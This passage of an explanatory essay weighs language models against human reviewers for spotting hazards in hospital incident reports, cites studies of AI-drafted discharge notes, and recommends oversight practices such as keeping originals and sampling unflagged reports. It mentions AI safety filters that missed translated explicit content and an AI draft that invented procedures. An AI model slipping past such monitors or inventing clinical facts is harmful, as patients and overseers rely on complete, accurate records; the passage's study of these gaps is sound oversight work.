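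The second model should read the original reports. If it reads only the first model's summary, it can't find a sentence that the summary left out, however different the two models are.

### How would people do without a model?

It is fairer to compare models with real reviewers than with an ideal one who reads 10,000 reports with full attention. People get tired, miss things and often have time for only a sample. A model biased against rare warnings may still find more of them than a person would, because it reads every report.

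Suppose a careful reviewer spots 90% of the serious reports they read, including those about unfamiliar hazards, but has time to read only 1,000 of 10,000 reports. If they choose reports at random, they have a 9% chance of finding any particular serious report. Suppose a model reads all 10,000 and spots 60% of familiar hazards but only 20% of unfamiliar ones. Despite its large bias against unfamiliar hazards, the model still finds more than twice as many of them as the reviewer.

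The model finds more hazards than a reviewer whenever its detection rate is higher than the reviewer's detection rate multiplied by the share of reports the reviewer reads. If a reviewer already reads every report, that product is 90%, and replacing the reviewer with this model would lose most of the unfamiliar hazards. Whether the model helps therefore depends heavily on what the hospital was doing before. The Canadian hospital study was encouraging because its model found far more of the severe reports than the reporting staff's ratings did, but its labels came from cases that specialists had already picked out.

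*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025) comes closest to comparing omissions directly. Six emergency doctors in South Korea wrote discharge notes for 50 cases, both on their own and by editing AI drafts. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports completeness ratings out of 5 of 4.03 for the doctors' own notes, 4.23 for the edited drafts and 4.34 for the unedited drafts, on a scale starting at 1. The doctors' editing therefore made the drafts slightly less complete, though some of what they cut may have been unnecessary.

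An audit of the 50 AI drafts found six omissions and one invention. In the six cases with omissions, 21 of the 36 notes that doctors wrote themselves lacked the same item. The researchers took this as a sign that the missing items were not critical to safety. It also shows that the doctors would often have left out what the model left out. But the audit started from the model's omissions, so it didn't count things that the doctors forgot and the model included, or measure which of them omitted more overall. The invention described procedures that nobody had carried out, and every doctor except the least experienced removed it.

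Other comparisons are mixed. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated AI summaries of simulated patient records above those by other clinicians in 25 of 70 cases, partly because the AI summaries did not leave out important information. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study at a Dutch hospital, both reviewers trusted 95.5% of doctors' letters and 85.3% of AI letters, although they rated the two equally complete in 88.4% of cases.

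Models can also help by reviewing people's work. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 visits to primary care clinics in Africa, where a model commented on the clinicians' records. Its comments led to major changes in 194 of the visits (13%). In one case, a clinician had assessed a child for a cough and abdominal pain. The model flagged long-term soiling, which can be a sign of constipation, and the clinician then examined and treated the child for constipation. This is encouraging because the first diagnosis had missed that detail. However, constipation is common, and a major change is not necessarily an improvement.

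None of these studies had people and models search thousands of reports for a hazard that nobody had described before. A hospital that can read only a small sample of its reports still has a strong case for using a model, because even a low detection rate would be an improvement. The evidence for letting a model replace people who currently read every report is much weaker.

### Practices that would help

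The most important precaution is to keep the original reports and make them searchable. Suppose the hospital learns next year that one make of pump has a faulty alarm. If it kept the originals, it can find the old report within minutes by searching for the pump's name, even though every summary left that name out. GovAI similarly recommends that policymakers specify what data developers must preserve for AI incidents. It also suggests trying out legal protection for developers who report early and candidly.

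Staff should write down what they saw before they read a model's draft, because a wrong draft can change a witness's memory. The hospital should also save the unedited drafts. Yesil recommends comparing the drafts with the final records to find errors reviewers left in, since the number of edits doesn't reveal them.

Someone should regularly read a random sample of the reports that the model did not flag. The sample is unlikely to catch an isolated mistake, but it is much more likely to catch one that the model makes repeatedly. If 50 of the roughly 9,900 unflagged reports describe a kind of hazard that the model always overlooks, a sample of 300 has about a 78% chance of including at least one of them.

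The hospital can improve the odds for rare equipment by sampling reports by make of device instead of purely at random. If its unflagged reports mention 300 makes, the reviewer could read one report about each. For a pump that appears in only five unflagged reports, this gives a one in five chance of reading the right one, for the same amount of work. Common devices get less attention this way, so it makes sense to alternate between this method and random sampling.

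Comparing two monitors can show overseers where to look more closely. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to find groups of conversations that a model had rated as concerning but that Anthropic's automatic safety filters rarely flagged. They found that the filters often missed translations of sexually explicit content. A hospital could similarly look for types of reports that staff rate as serious but the model doesn't.

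The hospital could also search automatically for precedents for every report, run an omission detector on important summaries, and plant test cases to measure what the model misses. A person still has to follow up on the results, which can't be taken for granted. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) reports a survey by the vendor Tradesafe in which only 23% of safety professionals said that AI-written safety documents get an independent review.

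The reading need not take long. A model with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 109 reports, and a sample of 300 unflagged ones would bring the total to about 409, or 4% of the original pile.
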